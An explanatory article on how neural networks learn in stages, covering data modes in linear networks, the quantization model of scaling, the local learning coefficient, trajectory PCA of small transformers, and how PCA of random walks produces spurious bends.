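The distinction between animals and plants is a data mode because the properties group the items that way, even though nothing is labeled as an animal or a plant. It is stronger than the distinctions between species because it involves all four items.

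The example comes from psychology, where Rogers and McClelland trained a nonlinear network on a larger set of living things in 2004. The network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. Saxe and colleagues proved that a deep linear network must learn in this order when its data come from a branching tree, in which each property passes from ancestor to descendant with a small chance of changing at every branch. Broader distinctions in such data always have larger singular values.

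Learning in this order produces temporary mistakes. When the network has learned only what all four items share, it predicts their average, which gives "salmon can fly" a value of 0.25 because one item in four flies. Learning the difference between animals and plants pushes the value towards 0.5, because one animal in two flies. The value returns to zero only when the network learns the canary-salmon mode. With the times above, it peaks at about 0.38 around 2.6τ. The error on this prediction rises for a while even though the total error never does. The assumption behind non-negative loadings therefore fails even in this simple case.

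A network can also learn narrow categories before broad ones. Saxe and colleagues constructed data in which items from different narrow categories are actively dissimilar, and there the narrow categories have the larger singular values. Some data modes have no name and are hard to think of as concepts. For example, if the items form a ring, in which each resembles its neighbours, the data modes are waves around the ring, and the network learns the slow waves before the fast ones.

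A category can also be too small for the network to find. In one noisy dataset with 1,000 items and 1,600 features, the number of items in a category times the number of features they share has to exceed about 1,265 if the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. A category of 40 items that share 40 features is large enough, but one of 30 items that share 30 features isn't.

Data modes differ from the modes of variation that trajectory PCA extracts. Suppose a researcher recorded the four-item network's predictions for all 28 item-property pairs at every checkpoint. The four data modes are orthogonal in that function space, but their learning curves all rise, so PCA would mix them, as it did capabilities A and B in the earlier example. The canary-salmon and oak-rose modes have identical learning curves, so no analysis of this one trajectory could separate them. Even when a network learns its data modes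 strictly separately, the principal components may not be those modes.

### Beyond linear networks

It is unclear how much of this carries over to a transformer. Saxe and colleagues compared their 2013 formula with a network that had a nonlinear function, tanh, between its layers. They trained it on 32 items with 1,000 features from a branching tree, and its learning curves resembled the predicted ones, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so the formula may describe early training well and become inaccurate as the weights grow. The theory also assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning a model that has already learned a great deal.

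Another obstacle is the loss function. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, the average of the per-token loss, but *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the 2013 solution to a simplified model of next-token prediction only by using squared error. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a model similar to Word2Vec, which represents words as points in space, learns the modes of a word co-occurrence matrix in sequence. That is closer to real text, but the model has no attention. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on the dynamics of linear modules to extend the theory to networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

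Recent theory has focused mainly on attention. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) solves the training dynamics of a transformer with linear attention that learns to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. Learning again separates into independent curves, one for each mode of the input data, and the loss alternates between plateaus and drops. Experiments with nonlinear attention showed similar behaviour, but the proof doesn't cover that case. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that linear attention with small initial weights learns only how much to scale each of a fixed set of directions, so one can follow each direction separately.

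Attention may also change the order in which a network learns patterns. In the model that *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses, the gradient of the attention weights vanishes when all the weights are zero, so the attention weights stay tiny throughout the first stage of training while the other weights grow. The network might therefore learn a pattern that depends on attention later, however strong that pattern is in the data.

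According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), theorists have proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular datasets, but proving them for the whole of training in deeper networks remains an open problem. Barez and colleagues say that attention heads in transformers specialise during training, but that nobody has fully established a link between this and saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

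The data don't always determine the order of learning either. When Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on their bit-string task from different random initialisations, the models learned the rules for the output bits in different orders and at different times. The growth law doesn't apply to those transformers, but it suggests how this could happen. Under that law, random starting values can decide which of two similarly strong data modes is learned first. If the modes are equally strong, the one with the larger starting value finishes first, and a tenfold difference in starting value shifts the half-learning time by about 1.15τ/*s*.

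### The quantization hypothesis

As language models get larger or train on more data, their average loss falls along a smooth power law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that this smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They conjecture that prediction depends on a large set of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. In their model, how often each quantum is useful follows a power law, and a well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first.

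The scaling law follows from this in a few lines. Rank the quanta from most to least frequently used, and let the share of tokens that depend on quantum *k* be

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where α is positive and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token depends on only one quantum, and its loss is *b* if the model lacks that quantum and *a* if the model has it. After the model has acquired the first *n*, the average loss is

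$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral, which lowers the exponent from α + 1 to α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, so the loss above its floor falls as size to the power −α.

Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of about 0.083 on the Pythia models. Under this theory, the frequency of a quantum would fall as its rank to the power −1.083. Because rare skills are numerous and each contributes very little, a model would need about 4,200 times as many quanta (2 to the power 1/0.083) to halve the part of the loss it can still remove.

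To predict how loss scales with training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*p*. The linear theory offers some support. If each skill has its own input, which appears in a share *p* of the examples, the inputs have unequal variances and so aren't whitened, but the modes still separate. For a target of 1, the growth law becomes τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*pu*(1 − *u*), and the half-learning time is proportional to 1/*p*. Under the 1/*p* assumption, the number of quanta a model has learned after *S* steps grows as *S* to the power 1/(α+1), and the loss above its floor falls as *S* to the power −α/(α+1). The exponent for the amount of training data is the same if each quantum needs a fixed number of examples.

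The theory works reasonably well on data built to satisfy it. Michaud and colleagues created 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies (α = 0.4). In each one, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. A network with one hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss declined smoothly. But the exponent relating average loss to training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Part of the gap arose because the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. The time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency *p* to the power −0.81 instead of −1, which would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35.

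On Pythia the error is in the opposite direction. A size exponent of 0.083 implies a step exponent of 0.077, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06. The loss on most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than one, so the theory holds only if most tokens depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find the quanta in a small language model by clustering its gradients. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the results of such searches often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

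### Skills that depend on other skills

The same paper criticises the hypothesis for treating skills as independent contributions that add up. Many skills, such as solving arithmetic word problems, seem to have prerequisites. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

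*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a Domino model, in which some skills start to develop only when others are complete. The Domino model predicts the same exponent for model size and training steps, whereas the quantization hypothesis predicts a smaller one for steps. The paper describes equal exponents as more consistent with published results, but doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. Both theories fail when skill frequencies are exactly proportional to 1/*k*, because they then predict no improvement from larger networks.

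*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the quanta but proposes that model size and data jointly determine how many a model learns, rather than each setting a separate limit. In this version, repeating the same text doesn't supply any new rare skills. This may describe the loss better, but it still treats the quanta as independent of each other.

If one missing prerequisite is holding back several skills, they could all improve soon after the model learns it, even if they have nothing else in common and differ greatly in frequency. PCA might well put them in one mode of variation. That mode would reflect a real event inside the model, but its highest-loading items would be a mixture of behaviours and might not include the prerequisite itself.

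## What has trajectory PCA found in transformers?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced trajectory PCA to transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They plotted the per-token losses of models at successive checkpoints on the main principal components. The path turned sharply around when induction heads formed. According to Hoogland and colleagues, the turn appeared in models with up to 13 billion parameters, more than 4,000 times the size of any transformer they trained themselves.

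Olsson and colleagues could already date the event from the bump in the loss curve and from the in-context learning score. The projection was a useful check because it uses the loss on every probe token, while the score compares only two positions in a passage. A sharp turn in the projection means that the pattern of improvement across those tokens changed, and that the change was large enough to redirect the main course of learning. The turn alone couldn't have shown that induction heads were involved.

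Hoogland and colleagues wanted to find such events without a score designed for the purpose. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a set of regression transformers with about 50,000. They then analyzed the saved checkpoints with trajectory PCA, which uses the model's outputs, and the local learning coefficient, which uses the shape of the loss around the model's weights. If both methods identified the same moments, those moments were more likely to matter.

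### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates how complex a model is at its current weights. The number of parameters is a poor measure of this complexity, because many of a network's weights can usually change in some combination without affecting the loss.

Near a minimum of the loss, the weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the LLC.

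If the model has one weight *w* and the loss is *aw*², the region is 2√(ε/*a*) wide, so λ is ½. If the loss is *aw*⁴, the width is proportional to ε^¼, so λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions add up, so a model with *d* weights that all affect the loss quadratically has an LLC of *d*/2. The constant *a* doesn't affect λ in any of these cases, so the LLC doesn't measure how steep the valley around the minimum is, although people often imagine complexity that way.

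Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint's weights *w*\*, a program takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss, adds random noise, and pulls them a little way back towards *w*\*. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

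$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here ℓₙ is the average loss on *n* training samples, and β controls how strongly the loss constrains the sampler. Hoogland and colleagues give β as 1/ln *n*. If many directions leave the loss almost unchanged, the noise raises the loss only slightly, so the estimate is low.

The formula gives the right answer in the simple cases above. If we ignore the pull towards *w*\*, the sampler visits each value of a single weight with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*aw*²). The average of *aw*² is then 1/(2*n*β), and multiplying by *n*β gives ½, whatever *a* is. For *aw*⁴ the same calculation gives ¼.

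The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The sampler might therefore continue downhill to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. In practice, a strong enough pull towards *w*\* gave stable estimates. But Hoogland and colleagues concede that their method "goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations", and their case for it depends on whether the results make sense.

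They divided training into stages by plotting the LLC estimates over time, smoothing the curve, and putting a boundary wherever it levelled off. A program can find the boundaries without further judgement once someone has chosen the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for what counts as level, but different settings can produce different boundaries.

### Five stages in a small language model

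The language model had two layers of attention heads and none of the other layers that a transformer normally has. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The LLC curve gave five stages:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
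| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The last column comes from separate measurements. For the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows every other token in the training data and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The match was closest at the end of the stage, when the predictions were only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible score. After that, deleting the model's information about token positions increased its loss. A model needs this information to use sequences longer than two tokens.

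The two parts of the induction circuit appeared in the third and fourth stages. Heads in the first layer began to attend to the preceding token during the third stage, and two heads in the second layer became induction heads during the fourth. By then the model was better at completing a name such as "Dursley" after seeing it once in the passage. Near the beginning of the second stage, the future induction heads were already reading information written by first-layer heads, well before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any measurable sign of induction.

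The changes in behaviour and structure line up with the boundaries, which supports them. This support is limited, because Hoogland and colleagues already knew roughly what this kind of model would learn. Several of their measurements came from earlier work on induction heads, and they chose the two-layer architecture to match that work. They also say that the list of changes may not be exhaustive, and the stages in the table come from a single training run.

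### Bends in the trajectory

Hoogland and colleagues found those boundaries without trajectory PCA, then used it as a check. The first three components of the language model's outputs explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. The researchers plotted the smoothed trajectory on each pair of these components and looked for two kinds of feature.

A cusp is a sharp point at which the path stops in that plot and may leave in a different direction. A vertex is a smooth bend at which the path follows a circle unusually closely. For example, the curve *y* = 1 − *x*² has a vertex at its top, where the best-fitting circle has radius 0.5 and its centre at (0, 0.5). At *x* = 0.3, the curve is still only 0.508 from that centre, so it has stayed close to the circle.

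Hoogland and colleagues counted a cusp or vertex only if all three plots had one at the same time and the centres were all projections of a single point in function space. They call that point, together with its time, a form. The point is a set of outputs on the probe set, so one can ask what a model with those outputs would predict. The model's trajectory passes around the form at some distance.

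They offer a toy account of how this could happen. Suppose an easy heuristic gives better answers than an untrained model on some of the inputs but isn't fully correct. Small changes in the weights bring the model closer to the heuristic, so its outputs on those inputs move toward the heuristic's answers first. They get about as close to those answers as they ever will and stay at roughly that distance for a while, before the slower process of learning the correct answers takes over. The model keeps improving on all the other inputs, so the total loss doesn't have to level off. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, by contrast, a new stage normally follows a plateau in the loss.

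The definition of a form is too strict for a model that keeps changing. If all three plots bend around the same centre, each component's distance from that centre must also be constant at that moment, which is possible only if the component has stopped changing for an instant. Hoogland and colleagues saw no moment when the whole trajectory stopped, so their forms satisfy the definition only approximately. At the first language form, for example, the PC1 score should have been either stationary or equal to the form's coordinate of 99, but it was still changing and stood at 109.

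They also calculated the distance between the model's unsmoothed outputs and each form throughout training. In each case they plotted, the distance had a long, flat minimum, which for the second language form lasted from about step 17,500 to step 25,000. The smoothing therefore probably didn't create the bends, although they had used smoothed curves to locate the forms.

### What the language forms contained

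The language model had two forms, at 7,000 and 17,700 steps. To interpret them, Hoogland and colleagues listed the places in the text where each form's outputs were most extreme, which is similar to sorting probe items by their loadings.

Where the first form had large positive outputs, the next token usually began with a space, meaning that a word had just ended. Where its outputs were large and negative, the next token usually continued the same word. They summarise this as a heuristic to keep words short. The loadings of PC1 showed the same division between new and continued words, so the first component in this model had a recognisable, if simple, meaning.

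The second form's outputs were extreme where the text repeats something, which is where an induction head helps. In one example, the word "diving", split into "d" and "iving", recurs after 32 tokens. Counting repeated patterns in the same way gave a different result for PC2. Someone who inspected only the loadings of the first few components might therefore have missed the connection with induction.

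The first form also makes the turn that Olsson and colleagues saw harder to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues identify that turn with the bend at 7,000 steps in their model. At that point the previous-token heads were starting to develop, but the induction heads had not yet appeared, and the form's outputs were mainly about where words end. At least in a model this small, a bend can occur close to when a mechanism appears and still consist mostly of some other change in the model's predictions.

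### Do the forms match the stages?

The second comparison uses the regression transformers, which learned to infer a hidden linear rule from a few examples in the context. During the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best guess without them. From then until step 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and its LLC rose by 149. In the third and fourth stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it specialised in typical inputs while its LLC fell. Many weights in the layers that rescale its internal signals went to zero during this period, which may partly explain the fall. The final stage lasted until step 500,000.

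The table compares every form with the nearest boundary from the LLC.

| Model | Step of the form | Nearest boundary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500 | 8% later |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,000 | 4% later |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2.5 times as late |
| Regression | 34,500 | 40,000 | 14% earlier |
| Regression | 106,100 | 126,000 | 16% earlier |
| Regression | 168,900 | 126,000 | 34% later |

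Both language forms are close to a boundary, but no form is near the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps. Two of the four regression forms are fairly close to a boundary. The one at 2,500 steps is well into the next stage, and the one at 168,900 steps isn't near any boundary, since the next boundary is at 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues count the first three regression forms as corroboration and take the fourth as a sign that the fourth stage has two parts.

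They also relaxed the criterion for a level LLC curve, which added candidate boundaries in the regression model at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps. The form at 168,900 steps is still 23% earlier than the nearest of these, and adding boundaries makes it easier for a form to be near one by chance. Overall, the agreement between forms and boundaries is good for the two language model boundaries that have a form, and mixed in the regression model. With six forms in total, it is hard to say how much of the agreement is coincidence.

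In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a later version of the same paper, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the LLC alone to divide training into stages. They still describe five stages in each model and interpret them in the same way, and they report similar divisions in runs with different random seeds. They don't use forms to corroborate the boundaries, so doubts about the forms don't weaken the case for the stages, which depends on the LLC curve and the measurements of behaviour and structure. Although the new title uses the word "drives", they describe their findings as preliminary evidence of a link between degeneracy, which the LLC measures, and development.

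### Memorised tasks and a general rule

Carroll and colleagues relied more on trajectory PCA. They trained a small regression transformer 24 times, varying the number of tasks in the training data from one to unlimited. Each task is a list of eight hidden weights. Each output in a sequence is the weighted sum of eight input numbers, plus noise, and the model has to predict it from the earlier examples.

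A model can predict the outputs in two quite different ways. One is to memorise all the tasks in the training data and work out which of them best explains the examples so far. The best way to do this is to average the memorised tasks, giving each a weight that depends on how well it fits:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\, t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here *t*ₘ is a memorised task, *E*ₘ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.125. The other way is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a task to the examples and shrinks the result towards zero:

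$$\hat{t} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where *X* contains the inputs so far and *Y* the outputs. Ridge regression doesn't refer to the training tasks at all, so it works equally well on new ones.

Suppose each input is a single number, the memorised tasks are 1 and −1, and the first example has an input of 1 and an output of 0.6. The memorising formula gives almost all its weight to the task 1 and estimates 1.00, while ridge regression estimates 0.6/1.125 ≈ 0.53. The memorising estimate is better if the true task is 1 and the noise was large. But if the true task is 0.6, which was not among the training tasks, the memorising estimate stays at 1 however many similar examples follow, while ridge regression reaches 0.59 after ten of them.

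Memorisation has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite number of training tasks, while ridge regression does for an unlimited number. When the number is finite but very large, the two make nearly the same predictions, so ridge regression's loss is only slightly higher.

### A detour towards the general rule

The first two components of the joint PCA explained only 27.5% of the variance. PC1 followed the loss. PC2 corresponded to the difference between the memorising formula and ridge regression, although both formulas were plotted only for reference and were not used to compute the PCA.

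The runs fell into several groups:

| Training tasks | Path in the plot | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Straight to memorisation | Memorisation |
| 6 or 8 | Slight detour towards ridge regression | Memorisation |
| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge regression, then away to memorisation | Memorisation |
| 182 or 256 | Towards ridge regression, then partly back | Between the two |
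| 362 or more | Straight to ridge regression | Ridge regression |

Carroll and colleagues call the temporary approach to ridge regression the transient ridge phenomenon. They confirmed it by testing the models on new tasks. In the runs with 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell almost to the level of ridge regression and then rose to that of memorisation. These models learned to handle unfamiliar tasks and then lost that ability, because their training rewarded greater accuracy on the familiar ones. The loss on new tasks was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 training tasks and about step 14,700 with 128. The PC2 curves turned at about the same times.

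PC2's large loadings on the third to fifth predictions also fit this interpretation, because the two formulas differ most when there are few examples. With enough examples from a training task, both give the right answer. PC3 loaded most on the first two predictions and PC4 on the later ones, so the components partly divide the variation by position. A PCA of only the final predictions would probably have missed most of the difference between memorisation and ridge regression.

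The plot leaves out nearly three quarters of the variation, which limits what one can conclude from it. Carroll and colleagues extended the analysis to four components and found that the run with 128 tasks turned away from ridge regression even more sharply in the plot of PC2 against PC4. They also caution that matching a formula's outputs on the probe set doesn't show that the transformer computes the formula internally, or that it would match the formula on every input.

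### Accuracy against complexity

If memorisation has a lower loss, that explains why the models end up memorising, but not why they approach ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues propose an explanation based on singular learning theory, in which the balance between accuracy and complexity shifts during training.

In Bayesian inference, a region of possible weights becomes more or less probable as data accumulate. Singular learning theory gives an approximate score for each region, called its free energy:

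$$F_n \approx n\ell + \lambda \ln n,$$

where *n* is the number of samples, ℓ is the loss at the best weights in the region, and λ is their LLC. Lower free energy means higher probability. The first term grows in proportion to *n* and the second only as its logarithm, so complexity can decide the outcome when there are few samples, but accuracy wins in the end.

Suppose memorisation has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and an LLC 20 higher. Ridge regression is more probable until 0.01*n* exceeds 20 ln *n*, at about 19,800 samples. With more training tasks, the difference in loss should shrink and memorisation should become more complex. If the loss difference were 0.005 and the LLC difference were 30, memorisation would become more probable at about 66,600 samples.

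This gives three predictions. With very few tasks, memorisation is more accurate and simpler, so a model should go straight to it. With an intermediate number of tasks, a model should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorisation later. With a large number, the switch should take so long that training ends first. The runs followed this pattern.

The argument also predicts how loss and LLC should vary, and Carroll and colleagues tested this on the trained models. The difference in loss between the two formulas shrank as the number of tasks increased. The LLC of the models that ended with memorisation rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the detours began, but it stopped rising above 32 tasks. They had not expected this plateau and suggest that the models were only partly implementing the memorising formula. They could not measure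 the LLC of memorisation with 362 or more tasks, because none of those runs ended with memorisation.

Estimates of the LLC during training gave less consistent support. In some of the runs with an intermediate number of tasks, the LLC jumped around when the model began to move away from the ridge regression solution, as expected if the model was moving to a more complex one. In other intermediate runs, which had more tasks, the jump was smaller or absent. The LLC was generally declining in all the runs at around the same time, which could have hidden a jump.

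A more basic problem is that the formula describes Bayesian inference, while transformers learn by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues think a similar principle governs gradient descent, but don't know its exact form. They also assume that the smaller terms in the free energy cancel out between the two solutions, and that the solutions at the end of training are the ones that attracted the model earlier. If either assumption is wrong, the explanation may be wrong too, even though the overall pattern fits.

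The results differ most clearly from the theory at high task diversity. The theory predicts that a model trained on any finite number of tasks will eventually memorise them, given enough data, but the runs with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. These models may have been too small to memorise so many tasks accurately, and smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds. They may also have needed longer training, but this is less likely because the models just below the threshold had begun to move away from ridge regression well before training ended. A third possibility is that the weights that went to zero late in training left the models less able to change. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion.

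### What was new

Much of what these projections revealed was already known. Raventós and colleagues had described the two formulas and the threshold between them in 2023, and Panwar and colleagues had reported in 2024 that performance on new tasks could improve and then get worse. Carroll and colleagues needed this earlier work to have any reference points to put on the plot. They say they treat the bend as meaningful only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks, since even a random walk can produce similar bends under PCA.

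However, the second component of their projection tracked how well the models would do on new tasks, even though the probe set contained none. A researcher who had never thought of testing new tasks would still have seen some runs turn back on PC2. She could have used the loadings to trace this to the early predictions, but would have had to work out what the difference was herself. The plot also showed that the pull towards ridge regression gradually strengthened as the number of tasks increased, which is hard to see in the final models alone.

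In the language model, the form at 17,700 steps recovered induction, which Hoogland and colleagues expected. The form at 7,000 steps is a better candidate for a discovery, because they had no measure of word endings beforehand and found the pattern by reading the projection. But their evidence is a count of extreme outputs in one small model, and they did not intervene to test whether the model relied on such a heuristic. The pattern is also more a tendency in the model's predictions than a capability. They gave times for all four regression forms and coordinates for the last three, but did not interpret the outputs.

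## Could the modes be an artefact of the projection?

A random walk is a path made of steps in random directions. It has no stages and involves no learning, yet trajectory PCA turns it into a smooth curve with a clear bend in the middle. A bend in the projection of a training run might therefore be unrelated to what the model learned.

This problem came up soon after researchers began to apply PCA to training. In 2016, Lorch projected the changing weights of neural networks onto their principal components. According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, the plots contained oscillations that were hard to explain, including Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it swings at different frequencies in two directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) then proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that random walks produce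 the same curves.

### What PCA does to a random walk

Suppose a walk takes *n* independent steps, each of length 1, in a space with many more than *n* dimensions. Let *X* be the table of positions, with one row per step. The time courses of the components are the eigenvectors of *XX*ᵀ, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values σₖ² of *X*.

1. Subtracting each position from the next recovers the individual steps, so *SX* = *R*. Here *R* contains the steps, and *S* has 1 on its diagonal and −1 just below it.
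2. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.01. *RR*ᵀ is therefore close to the identity matrix, which makes *XX*ᵀ close to (*S*ᵀ*S*)⁻¹.
3. Away from the ends of the walk, multiplying a time course *u* by *S*ᵀ*S* gives 2*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁ − *u*ₜ₊₁. For a cosine, the result is the same cosine times a constant:

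$$2\cos(\theta t) - \cos(\theta(t-1)) - \cos(\theta(t+1)) = 2(1-\cos\theta)\cos(\theta t).$$

4. Cosines are therefore the eigenvectors. For a long walk, the possible frequencies are θ = π*k*/*n* for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and centring removes the constant time course. The eigenvalues of *XX*ᵀ are the reciprocals of the constants in step 3:

$$\sigma_k^2 \approx \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

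Component *k* explains a share 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, because the sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is π²/6. That is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. The first 12 components explain about 95%, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

The score on component *k* follows *k* half-waves of a cosine during the walk. PC1 moves steadily from one extreme to the other, PC2 reverses direction once, at the midpoint, and PC3 reverses twice. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot of PC2 against PC1 is a parabola.

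Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. The steps can follow almost any distribution with an average of zero, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step partly continue the last one, leads to the same shares of variance in a very long walk. A pull towards a minimum changes the shares. If the pull removes 1% of the distance at every step, the walk behaves like a free one for roughly 50 steps, then wanders about seven step lengths from the minimum, and the later components explain more of the variance than they would in a free walk.

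### Smooth curves and small delays

Hess's *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion* (2000) addresses the same problem in research on proteins. Carroll and colleagues credit Hess's paper and Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) with proving the result for walks in continuous time. Shinn's paper also covers other smooth data, in which each measurement resembles the ones just before it. PCA can produce oscillating components from such data even when nothing in them oscillates, though the waves may be distorted. Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), points out that PCA optimises a particular statistical property, which need not lead to the most intuitive explanation of the data.

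Small differences in timing can create false components too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same pulse *z*(*t*), each shifted by a small time τ. A shifted pulse is approximately

$$z(t+\tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t),$$

so PCA finds a second component shaped like the pulse's rate of change, although the neurons have only one kind of response.

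A training run could produce the same effect. Suppose 40 tokens all depend on one skill, but the loss falls slightly earlier on the more common ones. If each loss follows the same S-shaped curve, the difference between an earlier curve and a slightly later one is a single bump. One of the PC-over-time curves could therefore leave its starting value and then return to it, like PC2 in the example with four items, even though the model had learned only one skill.

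### Why explained variance doesn't settle it

The table compares the shares for a random walk with those Hoogland and colleagues reported for their two transformers. Neither paper makes this comparison.

| Component | Random walk | Small language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| PC2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| PC3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| First three together | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

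The language model's shares are almost the same as those of a random walk. The regression model's PC1 share is larger and its PC2 share is about half the size, but that isn't clear evidence of learning either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a random walk also drifts steadily in one direction, PC1 aligns with the drift, so a strong drift can raise PC1's share well above 0.61.

The comparison is rough because the theorem assumes steps of equal size and equally spaced measurements. Real models usually change fastest early in training, and researchers often save checkpoints at uneven intervals. Still, a large share of variance in the first few components is not evidence that a model learned in a few distinct modes.

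Similar shares do not show that training is a random walk either. The derivation needs only steps of equal length at right angles to each other, and genuine learning can satisfy both conditions. Suppose a model learns one unrelated skill between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and each skill lowers the loss on its own ten tokens by the same amount. PCA would give cosine-shaped scores and shares close to 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07. PC1 would give the most weight to skills learned halfway through the run, and PC2 would contrast the skills from the first half with those from the second. Sorting the tokens by loading would show when the model learned them, but no component would correspond to a skill.

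Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined a real network, ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They saved its weights at every step for 1,500 steps each at the beginning, middle and end of training. The shares resembled those of a random walk with a large drift, and the plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to a random walk's. But they analysed weights, so their result doesn't show how closely trajectories in function space resemble random walks.

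### Why PC2 has to turn

We should expect PC2 to turn even without a random walk. PCA scores from a single run are uncorrelated. If PC1 rises throughout training, PC2 can't also rise throughout or fall throughout, because either would correlate it with PC1, so it must turn at least once. When PC1 tracks steady progress in a single run, we therefore can't infer anything about what the model learned from the mere fact that PC2 turns.

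The time of the turn could still be informative, but it depends partly on how fast the outputs change. If the researcher's 100 evenly spaced checkpoints came from a random walk with moves of equal size, PC2 would turn near step 25,000. If the walk moved ten times as far in each of the first ten intervals as in each later one, PC2 would turn near step 5,000. The only change around then is that the walk slows down. A turn in a training run could likewise mark a slowdown rather than a new kind of learning.

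The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* calls a random walk the "null hypothesis" for any ordered data with memory, and says that if a learning process is a random walk, its steps are random and no learning is happening. That is true of an actual random walk, but the model with unrelated skills shows that PCA can't identify one.

One commenter on the post warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing every plot that looks like a Lissajous curve. They said that if learning happens in stages, PC1 tends to track how far the model has developed. PC2 then tends to turn halfway through that development, even if the halfway point is far from the middle of the training steps. The commenter had seen this in several systems but had only part of a proof.

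### When a turn is still evidence

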